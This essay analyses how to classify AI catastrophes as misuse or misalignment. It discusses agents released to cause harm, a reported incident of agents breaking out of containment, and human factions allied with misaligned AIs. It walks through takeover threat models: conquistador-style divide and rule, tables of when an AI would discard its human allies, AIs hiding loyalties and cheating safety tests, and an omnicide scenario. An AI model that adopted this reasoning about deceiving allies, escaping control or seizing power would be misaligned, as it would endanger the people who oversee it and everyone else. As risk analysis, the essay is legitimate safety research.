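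However, the tests were not typical of ordinary use. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro discusses what is evidently the Hugging Face attack and notes that the developer had deliberately loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. An agent told to find security holes is also more likely than most to exploit one. The incidents therefore show what capable agents can do when they have such a task and weak containment, but not how often an agent doing office work would behave this way.

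### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Several writers object to calling these agents rogue. Deven Desai, a professor of law and ethics at Georgia Tech, argues in the Mapping Ignorance article that only people go rogue. The word suggests that the companies could have done little to control the agents. Desai thinks that anyone who fails to specify what software may do should not be surprised when it tries everything. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give a language model hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days.

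Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the Hugging Face attack if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

Desai and Newport are right that the companies are responsible, and a headline about rogue machines can obscure this. But their objection is mostly about blame, and an intrusion is just as dangerous to its victim if the agent was only trying to pass a test. Desai's confidence that the makers could have kept control also depends on the agent running on their own computers. It would not apply to an agent that someone had deliberately released on rented or stolen ones.

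"Rogue" also covers events that differ greatly in seriousness. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking in, breaking out and full escape. An agent breaks in when it gains access to a system it has no permission to use, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did both. Full escape would be more lasting, and was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026, though "perhaps nearby". According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

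An AI that escapes by accident has to get out of a company's computers and take its weights with it. A released agent can skip this step, because the releaser has already downloaded an open-weight model and started it somewhere no AI company can reach. The harder part would come later if the police arrested the releaser or the money ran out, because the agent would then have to pay for its own computers, replace the ones it lost and avoid notice for months. The criminal attacks of 2026 are poor evidence about whether an agent could do this, because they lasted between a few minutes and a few days and had human support.

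## Judging the danger of an alliance between people and a misaligned AI

The danger of an alliance between people and a misaligned AI (case 4) depends on what each side can do for the other and on how long the AI needs its human partners. Those partners could keep a fugitive agent running by renting computers for it, signing its contracts and answering awkward questions.

### What each side offers

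The human faction mainly offers the AI access. Its members may have passwords to the systems of an AI company, a ministry or an army. They also have legal standing. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot rely on a court to enforce a contract. (A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims while working towards them.) Until capable robots are common, an AI also needs people for physical work, such as carrying hard drives out of buildings and repairing generators.

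Human allies can also help a misaligned AI get people to obey. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Soldiers might follow a general who announced a new government, but they would be less likely to follow a computer program.

The AI offers its human allies plans, persuasion and technical advantage. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, warns that a few officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman help with strategy, propaganda, hacking and weapons development. Leaders could also replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them, so they would no longer need human support for a coup. This would appeal to any plotter, because any human accomplice might reveal the plan.

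An alliance with a misaligned AI also makes the human faction dependent on the AI. Once the faction replaces an officer with an AI, that officer can no longer refuse the leader's orders or notice that the AI is working against the faction. The faction follows plans that it understands less and less, because they work and because its members will face prison if they stop. Meanwhile, the AI needs the faction less, since it may need a password only once and robots can eventually do the physical work. A faction that mistakes its misaligned AI for a loyal tool is in the same position but takes fewer precautions.

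*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined scenario in which such an alliance might lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people. To avoid being switched off, an AI that makes social media content sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company. The employee takes the money, partly out of fear, and hands over the code of a more capable AI. The two AIs then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept them as the new government, and this side wins a world war with the AIs' help. The survivors lead pleasant lives while the AIs secretly build enough robots to run the economy alone, after which the AIs use the survivors as raw material.

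This is only a story, but the timing of the betrayal is plausible. The human allies are useful during the war and for some time afterwards, until the robots are ready. By then, they have no way to find out that they are no longer needed.

### The conquistadors

The Spanish conquest of Mexico suggests that a weak newcomer can win power through local allies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) recounts how Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Cortés gathered allies who resented Aztec rule, then took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán. In 1520 the Spaniards had to fight their way out of the city, with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion, and launched a general uprising with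 that city's help.

In the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. So about 99 per cent of the army that defeated the Aztecs was native. Later the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Kokotajlo adds two other cases. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and later ruled through puppets. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and again with crucial help from local allies. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI takeover might therefore be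 a war of "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than one between humans and robots. The side with the advisers would win, and the advisers would somehow end up as the real rulers.

One objection is that the conquistadors were lucky in their timing. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro found the Incas in the middle of a plague and a civil war. When readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited the claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this limit after reading three long history books. Afonso's campaign supports removing the limit, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso only wanted ports, so none of the three cases is a conquest of an entire empire that was free of both disease and internal revolt.

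Some critics, drawing on recent historians, doubt that "conquest" is the right word, because the Spanish had little control over most of the population for a long time. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk add that the Spanish governed through local elites, kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and faced native rebellions in Mexico until 1933. Kokotajlo answers this kind of criticism by arguing that people have lost once they have no realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This is a good answer to whether humanity could lose control of its future, but it is less helpful for judging how an individual ally would fare.

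Cortés's allies also had their own aims. One commenter, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that many mutually hostile peoples looked for allies against each other, and especially against the strongest local power. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans were using each other. This makes the case more like case 4, where the faction also thinks it is using the AI.

The Tlaxcalans did fairly well out of their alliance with the Spanish, at least compared with their neighbours. According to the same discussion, they had a favoured status under Spanish rule. The Spanish still needed local people to govern, fight and work, which gave them a reason to treat some groups better than others. An AI with enough robots would not need people for these tasks, so the faction in case 4 might fare much worse than the Tlaxcalans.

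Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, says the conquistadors' victories prove nothing about AI. Part of their advantage may have been experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had invaded other places before. No AI will have practised taking over the world, though Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for this. The victories do show that a newcomer can win with an army made up almost entirely of other people, so we can't dismiss an AI as harmless just because it starts with few resources.

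### Divide and rule

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, argued in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a misaligned AI could "divide and rule" in the same way. It would offer greedy people opportunities to increase their power, and its influence would grow with theirs. The AI could help a president weaken a court, or a chief executive push aside a board, without having to persuade either to betray humanity, since each would see it only as a useful adviser. Davidson thinks this would be harder where institutions prevent people from seizing power illegitimately.

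*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model to help explain why groups facing a common threat have benefited from uniting, and why the threat has benefited from dividing them. Its present-day example is the dispute between people worried about AI's current harms and people worried about its future ones. A dispute like this can benefit the threat even if the threat did nothing to start it.

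Another participant in the discussion with Davidson argued that anyone attempting a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The leader has to trust the AI to carry out the coup. Because most people oppose the plan, the leader can't easily ask engineers or outside auditors to test the AI if it seems suspicious, as an honest company could. Using a second AI as a check is also risky, since a well-behaved one might report the plot.

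Davidson lists steps a plotter might take, such as getting one company's AIs into the military or acting on an AI's plan without fully understanding it. A plotter might also train the AI to hide its secret loyalty and cheat on safety tests. This seems especially reckless, because the AI would then have learned most of what it needs to hide any disloyalty from the plotter.

None of this shows that the AI would be disloyal. If it really does what the leader wants, a successful coup produces a human dictator and belongs with case A. One participant suggested that we could tell afterwards, because an AI that handed power back to the leader would probably be aligned. Another replied that a misaligned AI might keep using people until some later point. A leader who is still in office a year after the coup therefore can't conclude that the AI is loyal. The AI might, for instance, keep a human leader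 to help with foreign relations, which makes it hard to say whether people or AIs have taken over.

### When the AI would keep its word

Suppose the AI has promised the faction a share of power and cares only about its own ends. It will discard the faction when the share is worth more to it than the faction's future help plus what it would lose by breaking the promise. Those losses include harm from any revenge the faction could take and any damage to the AI's dealings with others. The invented numbers below measure value to the AI, with total power over the world worth 100.

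| Stage | Promised share | Faction's future help | Cost of breaking the promise | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the struggle | 30 | 50 | 20 | Keeps its word, since 30 is less than 70 |
| Soon after victory | 30 | 20 | 15 | Keeps its word, since 30 is less than 35 |
| Once robots do the work | 30 | 3 | 5 | Discards the faction, since 30 is more than 8 |

The AI behaves perfectly in the first two stages, so the faction can't use its good record to predict what it will do in the third. It will keep its word then only if one of the numbers changes. The faction could ask for less than 8, but few people would risk prison for so little. It could also try to keep control of something the AI can't replace, such as the only means of shutting down its computers. If this raised the AI's loss from betrayal from 5 to 28, the total would be 31 and the AI would keep the bargain. But a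 more capable AI would have every reason to look for a way around such a device, and would probably find one.

The AI might also place little value on the faction's share. Redwood Research describes possible AIs that have modest wants, or whose desire for more fades as they get more. If such an AI already had 70 and valued the faction's 30 at only 5, it would keep its word in every row. A faction can't count on this because it has no reliable way to find out what the AI wants.

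Giving a faction its reward in advance works badly when the reward is power. A faction that received money early could spend it and enjoy the results, but if it received control of a province, a stronger AI could take the province back.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. Thompson, an economist, considers an AI far stronger than people that cares nothing for their welfare but wants what they produce. If it takes everything now, people will have less reason to produce anything later. Let *G* be what it gets by taking everything this year, *g* what it can then get in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year by taking only part. Let *d* be the value it places on next year's gains as a fraction of this year's. The AI does better by holding back if

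*d*(*G* − *g*) ≥ *G* − *T*.

The left side of the inequality is the AI's loss next year, discounted because it comes later, and the right side is the extra gain from taking everything now. If we invent values of 100 for *G*, 10 for *g* and 30 for *T*, the AI holds back when *d* is at least about 0.78. When *d* is 0.8, taking a share every year is worth 150 in total, while taking everything is worth 140. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and therefore to tax people rather than ruin them. The AI has a further reason to hold back if rival AIs exist and people can move between them.

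This argument depends on people remaining productive compared with whatever could replace them. Suppose the AI could fill the same land with machines that brought in 40 a year. Taking everything would then give it 100 this year and 40 in each later year, which is better than 30 a year however patient the AI is. Thompson replies that the AI might still leave simple work to people so that it could use its own computing power for something more valuable. But supporting people also takes food and land, and the reply fails if robots would take fewer resources to maintain.

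The essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, gives two reasons to expect betrayal. An AI probably won't value promises for their own sake, as many people do, and once it is superintelligent nobody can punish it for breaking them. Even an AI that could bind itself couldn't prove this to people, who can't read its mind well enough to tell a real commitment from a lie. The essay allows that weaker AIs may keep deals, but a weak AI's promise may not bind the stronger one it becomes. That would be a serious problem for a faction whose AI ally improved itself during the struggle.

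### An AI too strong to need allies

The faction has bargaining power only if the AI needs help. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic arguments for existential risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily, in many different ways. Such an AI might use a few people to save time early on, but it would have little need to promise them power. The essay argues that an AI without this advantage faces a much more complicated choice about whether to seek power at all. Allies could then turn a hopeless attempt into a promising one.

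Alliances therefore matter mostly while AIs are strong enough to be worth joining but too weak to win alone. Nobody knows how long this period will last. Few factions could form and plan a coup in a few weeks, but ten years would give ambitious politicians and generals plenty of time to consider one.

### Rival partners

An AI that needs allies might prefer other AIs. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that two superintelligences could make binding deals by examining each other's minds, which people can't do. It cites a mathematical result about simple programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two FairBots do cooperate, even when written in different languages. This shows that such deals are possible in principle, but real AIs are far harder to analyse than FairBot.

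The Hugging Face attack is more practical evidence, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in it without human partners. But they were all working on the same kind of test and had no power to divide up afterwards. Agents with conflicting aims might find it much harder to agree, though their quarrels wouldn't necessarily save us. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés conquered Mexico even though he had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

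A weak AI may also expect stronger ones to replace it soon. Redwood Research argues that it could then side with either people or its successors, and that people have the advantage because they can already negotiate with it openly. A future AI can't agree to anything yet and may not share the weak AI's goals.

Redwood Research proposes that developers make deals with misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over on their own. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that legally served the AI's interests. The foundation would hold back most of the money until people could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

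If such offers were generous enough, the public might outbid a faction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faction offers an AI 50 out of 100 for helping with a coup that has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the AI gets nothing when the coup fails, the offer is worth 10 to it on average. A public offer of 15 that the AI thinks is 80 per cent likely to be honoured is worth 12, so the AI does better by accepting it. But an AI that plans to discard the faction expects to keep all 100 if the coup succeeds, which makes the coup worth 20. The public would then have to offer more than 25, or more than 40 if the AI thought the offer only 50 per cent likely to be honoured.

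Humanity can't easily make such an offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that "all of future humanity" doesn't exist yet, so it cannot negotiate. People alive today have no authority to give away the far future, and many would refuse because they underestimate the danger. A single company can promise money or computing power, but a later government might confiscate it. Some of the AI's promises are also hard to verify. People can check evidence of past sabotage straight away, but may need years to find out whether an AI has given up trying to take over.

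AIs also have good reason to doubt what people tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that developers routinely lie to AIs during tests, so an AI may suspect that a genuine offer is another test. It proposes that companies publish rules about when they will be honest. A faction faces the same doubt and may find it harder to overcome, because a secret plot looks very much like something a safety tester would invent. But the faction can act quickly, while the public may still be arguing about whether to negotiate. And if talking to misaligned AIs about payment becomes normal, someone with access to one can more easily make a private deal.

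### People who have already acted for an AI

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small version of such a deal, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried with the model Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let Claude take its objections directly to Fish. The experiment shows that people will keep a promise to an AI when it costs them little, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do if someone offered it power.

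Some people also argue that AIs should have legal rights. Transformer quotes Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, who thinks AIs should be able to own property and make contracts whether or not they are conscious. Otherwise, he argues, an AI that wants something can only get it by seizing power. His argument is openly about safety, so it isn't evidence of a conspiracy. Such rights might make an alliance with a faction less attractive to an AI by giving it lawful ways to get what it wants. They would also let it hire people and rent computers without a faction's help.

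Larger numbers of people have already acted out of attachment to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its chatbot in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. The protest is fairly strong evidence that an AI can gain human defenders without planning to, but it is weak evidence for case 4 because the users wanted a product back and nobody was offering them power.

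None of these people joined a misaligned AI in a bid for power. The agent that invented human identities during the AI Security Institute's tests comes closer in one respect, because it sought a person's help with something harmful. But it relied on deception and offered no bargain. An AI that can get what it needs by posing as a colleague or an employer has less reason to promise anyone a share of power, and the people who help it may never learn they were working for an AI.

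## Assigning a case to misuse or misalignment

Two people can agree on every fact of a case and still classify it differently. Suppose a criminal releases an AI agent to extort money from hospitals, and the agent later takes over power stations for its own purposes and causes a catastrophe. One person might call this misuse because a criminal started it, while the other calls it misalignment because the criminal wanted ransom payments, not a blackout. Each is applying a reasonable rule, probably without having stated it.

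### Who started it and whose aims prevailed

The initiating-act rule assigns a catastrophe to misuse if a person's deliberate wrongful or reckless act started it. Similarly, we blame an arsonist for a fire even if the wind carries it much further than the arsonist wanted. The rule is easy to apply early, because an investigator only needs to know how the episode began. It also identifies someone whom the police or an AI company might have stopped.

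The word "reckless" can make the rule too broad, since a pessimist may think that anyone who trains a highly capable AI is reckless. Case B, in which an AI does harm that nobody intended, would then count as misuse, and almost nothing would count as misalignment. Restricting the rule to people who intend harm avoids this, but it excludes case 3 from misuse, because the releaser wishes nobody harm. A commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* suggests that negligent harm sits between accident and misuse. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. So classifying case 3 as misalignment need not excuse the releaser.

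The start of an episode can also be unclear. Case 4 might start with the faction's plot or with the training that produced the misaligned AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the AI approaches an employee first, sending a robot with a bag of cash. The employee does wrong by taking the money but did not start the episode.

The final-control rule classifies a catastrophe by whose aims govern the outcome. It is misuse if the people get what they wanted, and misalignment if the AI gets what it wanted at their expense. Cases 2, 3 and 4 are all misalignment under this rule, because in each the AI ends up pursuing its own ends. Case 1 is misuse because the releaser wanted extinction and the agent caused it, even though no person was in control by then.

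But suppose the releaser in case 1 changes their mind after a week and tries to recall the agent, but it carries on. The outcome now matches what the releaser originally wanted but not what they want now. To apply the rule, we have to decide which aims count. The aims at the moment of release seem the natural choice, because that is when the person chose to give up control.

The final-control rule also requires us to know how a case ends. Until the AI discards the faction, case 4 looks the same as case A, in which people use an AI to do harm and stay in control. If the police stop the extortion agent after the first ransom payment, the case is misuse, but the same agent a week later would be a case of misalignment. This matters little to a forecaster, who has to imagine an ending anyway, but it makes the rule nearly useless to anyone who must decide how to respond during an attack.

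### But-for tests

In a but-for test, we ask whether the harm would still have happened without a given cause. For mixed cases, we can apply the test to both the person (would the harm have happened without the person's act?) and the AI (would it have happened if the AI had done only what it was told?). The answers can differ between harms in the same case, so we have to specify which harm we mean. In case 2, an obedient agent would still have carried out the extortion but would not have gone on to anything worse. In the table below, "the harm" is the final catastrophe.

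| Case | Initiating-act rule | Final-control rule | Would the harm have happened without the person's act? | Would it have happened if the AI had done only what it was told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent released with orders to destroy humanity | Misuse | Misuse | No | Yes |
| 2. Agent released to commit a limited crime | Misuse | Misalignment | No | No |
| 3. Agent released by someone who thinks AI should be free | Misuse, if the release was reckless | Misalignment | No | No, unless the releaser told it to do as it liked |
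| 4. Faction allied with a misaligned AI | Misuse, unless the AI started the plot | Misalignment | Only if the AI could have won alone | No, though the faction might have ruled as dictators |

The answers about the person concern this particular catastrophe. Whether a different AI would soon have caused another is a separate question, which pessimists consider very important.

In cases 2 and 3, both answers are no. The catastrophe required both a person who released the agent and an agent that went beyond its orders, so removing either would have prevented it. These are mixed cases in the strictest sense, and we can't use the but-for tests to decide whether to call them misuse or misalignment, because the tests identify all the necessary causes but don't rank them.

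Ordinary accidents have several necessary causes too. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash would not have happened if emergency braking had been on, and the engineers might have left it on if they had been under less pressure.

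Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the labels "misuse" and "accident" draw attention only to the last step in the chain of events leading to harm. Calling something misuse leads us to think about changing a malicious person's motives or access, while calling it an accident leads us to think about making an engineer more careful. They recommend also asking about structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that would have kept the risk about the same even if any one person had behaved better. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

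Case 1 has the same row in the table as case A would have. In both, a person wanted the harm, the harm depended on that person's act, and an obedient AI was enough to cause it. All four methods therefore classify case 1 as plain misuse. None of them captures the fact that nobody can stop the agent once it is running, so anyone classifying cases to plan an emergency response would need to record that separately.

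### When a faithful agent and an unfaithful one both destroy

The but-for test about the AI, which asks whether the harm would have happened had the agent done only what it was told, also fails in Case 1. Suppose two agents are each released with an order to destroy humanity. The first obeys and kills everyone. The second ignores the order but kills everyone anyway, because it wants the planet's resources for its own project and people are in the way. The test gives the answer "yes" for both agents. That is reasonable for the first, but for the second it suggests that the agent's own goals made no difference, although they are the reason everyone died.

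But-for tests fail whenever two causes would each have been enough. If two arsonists separately set fire to a house, and either fire would have destroyed it, then removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so the test absurdly implies that neither arsonist burned it down. Similarly, the unfaithful agent would kill everyone for its own reasons if it had no order, and would kill everyone out of obedience if it had no ends of its own, so only stopping the release would have saved anyone.

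An investigator could avoid this problem by looking at what actually happened, rather than what would have happened, and asking which goal the agent's plans served. But an agent following the order and one pursuing its own project may behave identically as long as both goals call for the same steps, such as copying itself to more computers. Their behavior would differ only later, for example if the order was to destroy everything, including machines, and the second agent began building factories. Even if ChaosGPT had been much more capable, its behavior would have been hard to interpret, since its operator had supplied its hostile motives.

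A planner may not need to settle the question. For both the faithful and the unfaithful agent, a "yes" means that making the agent more obedient to its releaser would have saved nobody. This is an extreme version of the misuse risk that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see in well-aligned AI. The but-for test guides the planner correctly here, even though it misidentifies why people died.

The result also depends on whose instructions count. An AI company may have trained its model to refuse orders to kill people. If "what it was told" includes that training, an agent that does only what it was told will refuse the releaser's order, and the answer in case 1 changes from yes to no. The second agent in the ChaosGPT video behaved a little like this when it insisted on its commitment to peace. But if someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, no such instruction remains. Anyone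 who applies the test should therefore say whether they mean the developer's instructions or the releaser's. The table uses the releaser's.

### Where published schemes put a deliberate release

Published lists of AI risks have included deliberate release since at least 2015, but they place it in different categories. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous AIs by how and when they became dangerous. Either someone made the AI dangerous on purpose, someone made a mistake, something in the environment affected it, or it independently modified itself. Each can happen before or after deployment, which gives eight categories in total.

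Yampolskiy's scheme is close to the initiating-act rule. It puts someone who gives a working AI dangerous orders, as in case 1, under "on purpose, post-deployment". It does the same with activists who help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free, which is close to case 3. But the activists' AI was already unsafe, perhaps because of a design mistake, so the case could also go under "by mistake, pre-deployment". Yampolskiy acknowledges that most problems fit several categories and says he lists each under the one where it is most likely to occur.

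This scheme is good for checking that a list of dangers has no large gaps. It includes causes that most people would forget, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory. It is less good for showing how important each danger is, since a category with one strange possibility looks as important as a category with a common one. Yampolskiy takes the unusual view that deliberate malevolence is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs an AI to be malevolent can also build in every other kind of flaw.

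Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI risks into four categories, with causes that resemble Yampolskiy's. Malicious use is intentional, the AI race between companies and countries is environmental, organizational failures are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal. They put ChaosGPT under malicious use, in a passage that begins by warning that malicious actors could "intentionally create rogue AIs". Their separate rogue AIs category covers systems that go wrong by themselves, for example by pursuing a flawed objective to an extreme or by drifting away from their original goals.

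This arrangement is consistent if the categories describe causes, because a person caused ChaosGPT. It suits a reader who wants to know whom to stop, but a reader who looks up "rogue AIs" to find out how likely an uncontrolled AI is will miss the ones that someone created on purpose.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published two years later with Hendrycks again as first author, moves ChaosGPT to a different category. It divides threats to national security into rival states, terrorists and loss of control. It puts Aum Shinrikyo under terrorism but ChaosGPT under loss of control, on the grounds that one person who unleashes a capable AI without safeguards is enough to cause such a loss. Nobody had learned anything new about ChaosGPT in the meantime. The classification changed because the newer scheme sorts a release by the resulting condition, while the older one sorts it by the person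 who caused it. The change does not mean that experts had become less worried about malicious people.

Other recent schemes also classify deliberate release as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions they can no longer follow, from active loss of control, in which an AI undermines attempts to control it. It then divides active cases by whether someone designed or instructed the AI to do this. Case 1 therefore falls under active loss of control, in a separate category from cases in which nobody did so.

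In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treat loss of control as a malfunction. They also discuss an AI that undermines control because someone told it to, though an agent that follows orders has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. A reader who counts only the risks listed under "malicious use" will miss case 1, even though whoever releases the AI is acting maliciously.

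There is still a good reason for the arrangement. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires an AI with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Researchers can study the capabilities without regard to motive, since an agent needs much the same skills to survive whether it is following orders or pursuing its own goals. Someone who releases an AI deliberately can supply the other two conditions by ordering the harm and giving the agent money, accounts and an internet connection. The arrangement makes it easy to see that tests of a model's own tendencies are of little use for assessing case 1.

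*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that loss-of-control scenarios range from accidental to intentional. It names deliberate release as a route to loss of control and cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs that the concern is immediate. Existing agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. The makers of these agents need not wish anyone harm, so a scheme that included such agents only under malicious use would probably miss them.

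### Whose intent counts

Schemes that classify cases by intent have to specify whose intent counts. Shah and colleagues use the developer's for both misuse and misalignment, and define misalignment as an AI knowingly doing harm against the developer's intent. If a stranger releases a company's model with orders to kill everyone, the case seems to fit both definitions, since the user gave a harmful order and the AI knowingly carried it out.

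If a cult trains its own model and releases it to kill everyone, the case fits neither definition, because nobody has acted against the developer's intent. Similarly, if the faction in case 4 runs the AI company, its attempt to seize power doesn't count as misuse. The case does count as misalignment when the AI betrays the faction, because the AI is then acting against the developer's intent.

This is less of a mistake than it looks, because Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are not a categorization. They are writing for developers that want to prevent harm and can therefore assume their own intentions are good. Legislators can't assume that about developers, so they should count a developer's wrongdoing as misuse regardless of who owns the model. Open-weight models make the definition harder to apply, because anyone who downloads a model and retrains it also becomes a developer.

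Shah and colleagues also distinguish misalignment from misuse by how each can be found. Misalignment results from something in the model or its training, so in principle one can find it by examining the model alone, whereas finding misuse requires looking at how people use the model. An extortion agent that will one day pursue its own ends has a fault that a good enough inspection could discover before release. The faithful agent in case 1 might pass the same inspection if the inspector checked only that it followed instructions, since the fault lies in the order it was given. Nobody can yet inspect models this well, so for now the distinction helps more in thinking about a case than in deciding one.

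Shah and colleagues class a harm as structural if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Stopping the only person willing to release a dangerous agent would prevent the harm, but if dozens are willing, stopping one changes little, and deliberate release begins to look structural. Elsewhere they limit structural risks to harms that no person or AI intends, which would exclude case 1. But it is easy to imagine case 3 becoming structural if enough people came to believe that AIs should be free.

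*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) treats these questions separately. This Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database held 1,725 risks from 74 published lists by March 2026. For each risk, it records whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The label "Other" covers unclear cases and harm that arises from people and AIs interacting.

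Separate records avoid some of the confusion over ChaosGPT, because one can search for intentional harm by humans without first deciding whether the result was a rogue AI. But each risk gets only one entry for the cause and one for intent, which is too few for a mixed case. In case 2, the criminal intended extortion and the AI intended whatever came next. If we enter the cause as "other" and the harm as "intentional", nobody can tell who intended what. It would be better to give each party its own line:

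| Party in case 2 | What it did | What it was trying to achieve | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Released the agent | Ransom payments | At the start |
| Agent | Went beyond its orders | Ends of its own | After the release |

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or AIs is a simplification, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. They assigned about 42 per cent of the risks to AI, 38 per cent to humans and 21 per cent to "other". These figures show how often each kind of cause appears in the risk lists, so a danger that one list splits into five entries counts five times. The database doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. It is most useful for finding risks that other lists have left out, such as those from many AIs interacting, which only 7 per cent of the lists included.

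### Two labels

One solution is to label a case as both misuse and misalignment, as Shah and colleagues do. Slattery and colleagues have a second classification, by type of harm, in which a risk may belong to several groups. Two labels work well for describing a case or choosing defences. For example, deciding whether the criminal or the agent was the real cause wouldn't help anyone prevent case 2. Ngo would drop the distinction altogether, but then nobody could tell a legislator how much of the danger involves a guilty person.

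Giving a case both labels can lead to double counting when someone adds up the risks. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, with 5 percentage points for misuse alone, 30 for misalignment alone and 15 for cases that are both. If the forecaster counts the mixed cases under both headings, misuse comes to 20 and misalignment to 45, which add up to 65. To get back to 50, the forecaster must divide the 15 points between the two headings. The initiating-act rule might assign them all to misuse and the final-control rule nearly all to misalignment, so the original disagreement about how to classify these cases returns.

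Splitting the 15 points equally would be meaningless. In case 2, either stopping the release or making the agent obedient would prevent the whole catastrophe, so each measure counts for all of that case's points. The forecaster should publish 5, 30 and 15 as separate figures, so that someone deciding how much to spend on stopping releasers can see that up to 20 points are at stake.

The forecaster still has to decide which cases belong in the 15. Almost every misaligned AI has a developer who might have been more careful, and almost every criminal who uses a company's model gets past training meant to make it refuse. If slight carelessness or a single failed refusal is enough, nearly all 50 points belong to both categories and the three figures are uninformative. A stricter forecaster might count only cases in which both but-for answers are no, but that would put case 1 under misuse alone,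 even though its releaser is murderous and its agent is unstoppable.

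## How pessimists about alignment count these cases

A pessimist about alignment would probably count all four mixed cases as misalignment, more because of a belief about AI than because of any rule of classification. The belief is that a sufficiently capable system would ignore the wishes of whoever released it or allied with it, so those wishes would hardly affect the outcome.

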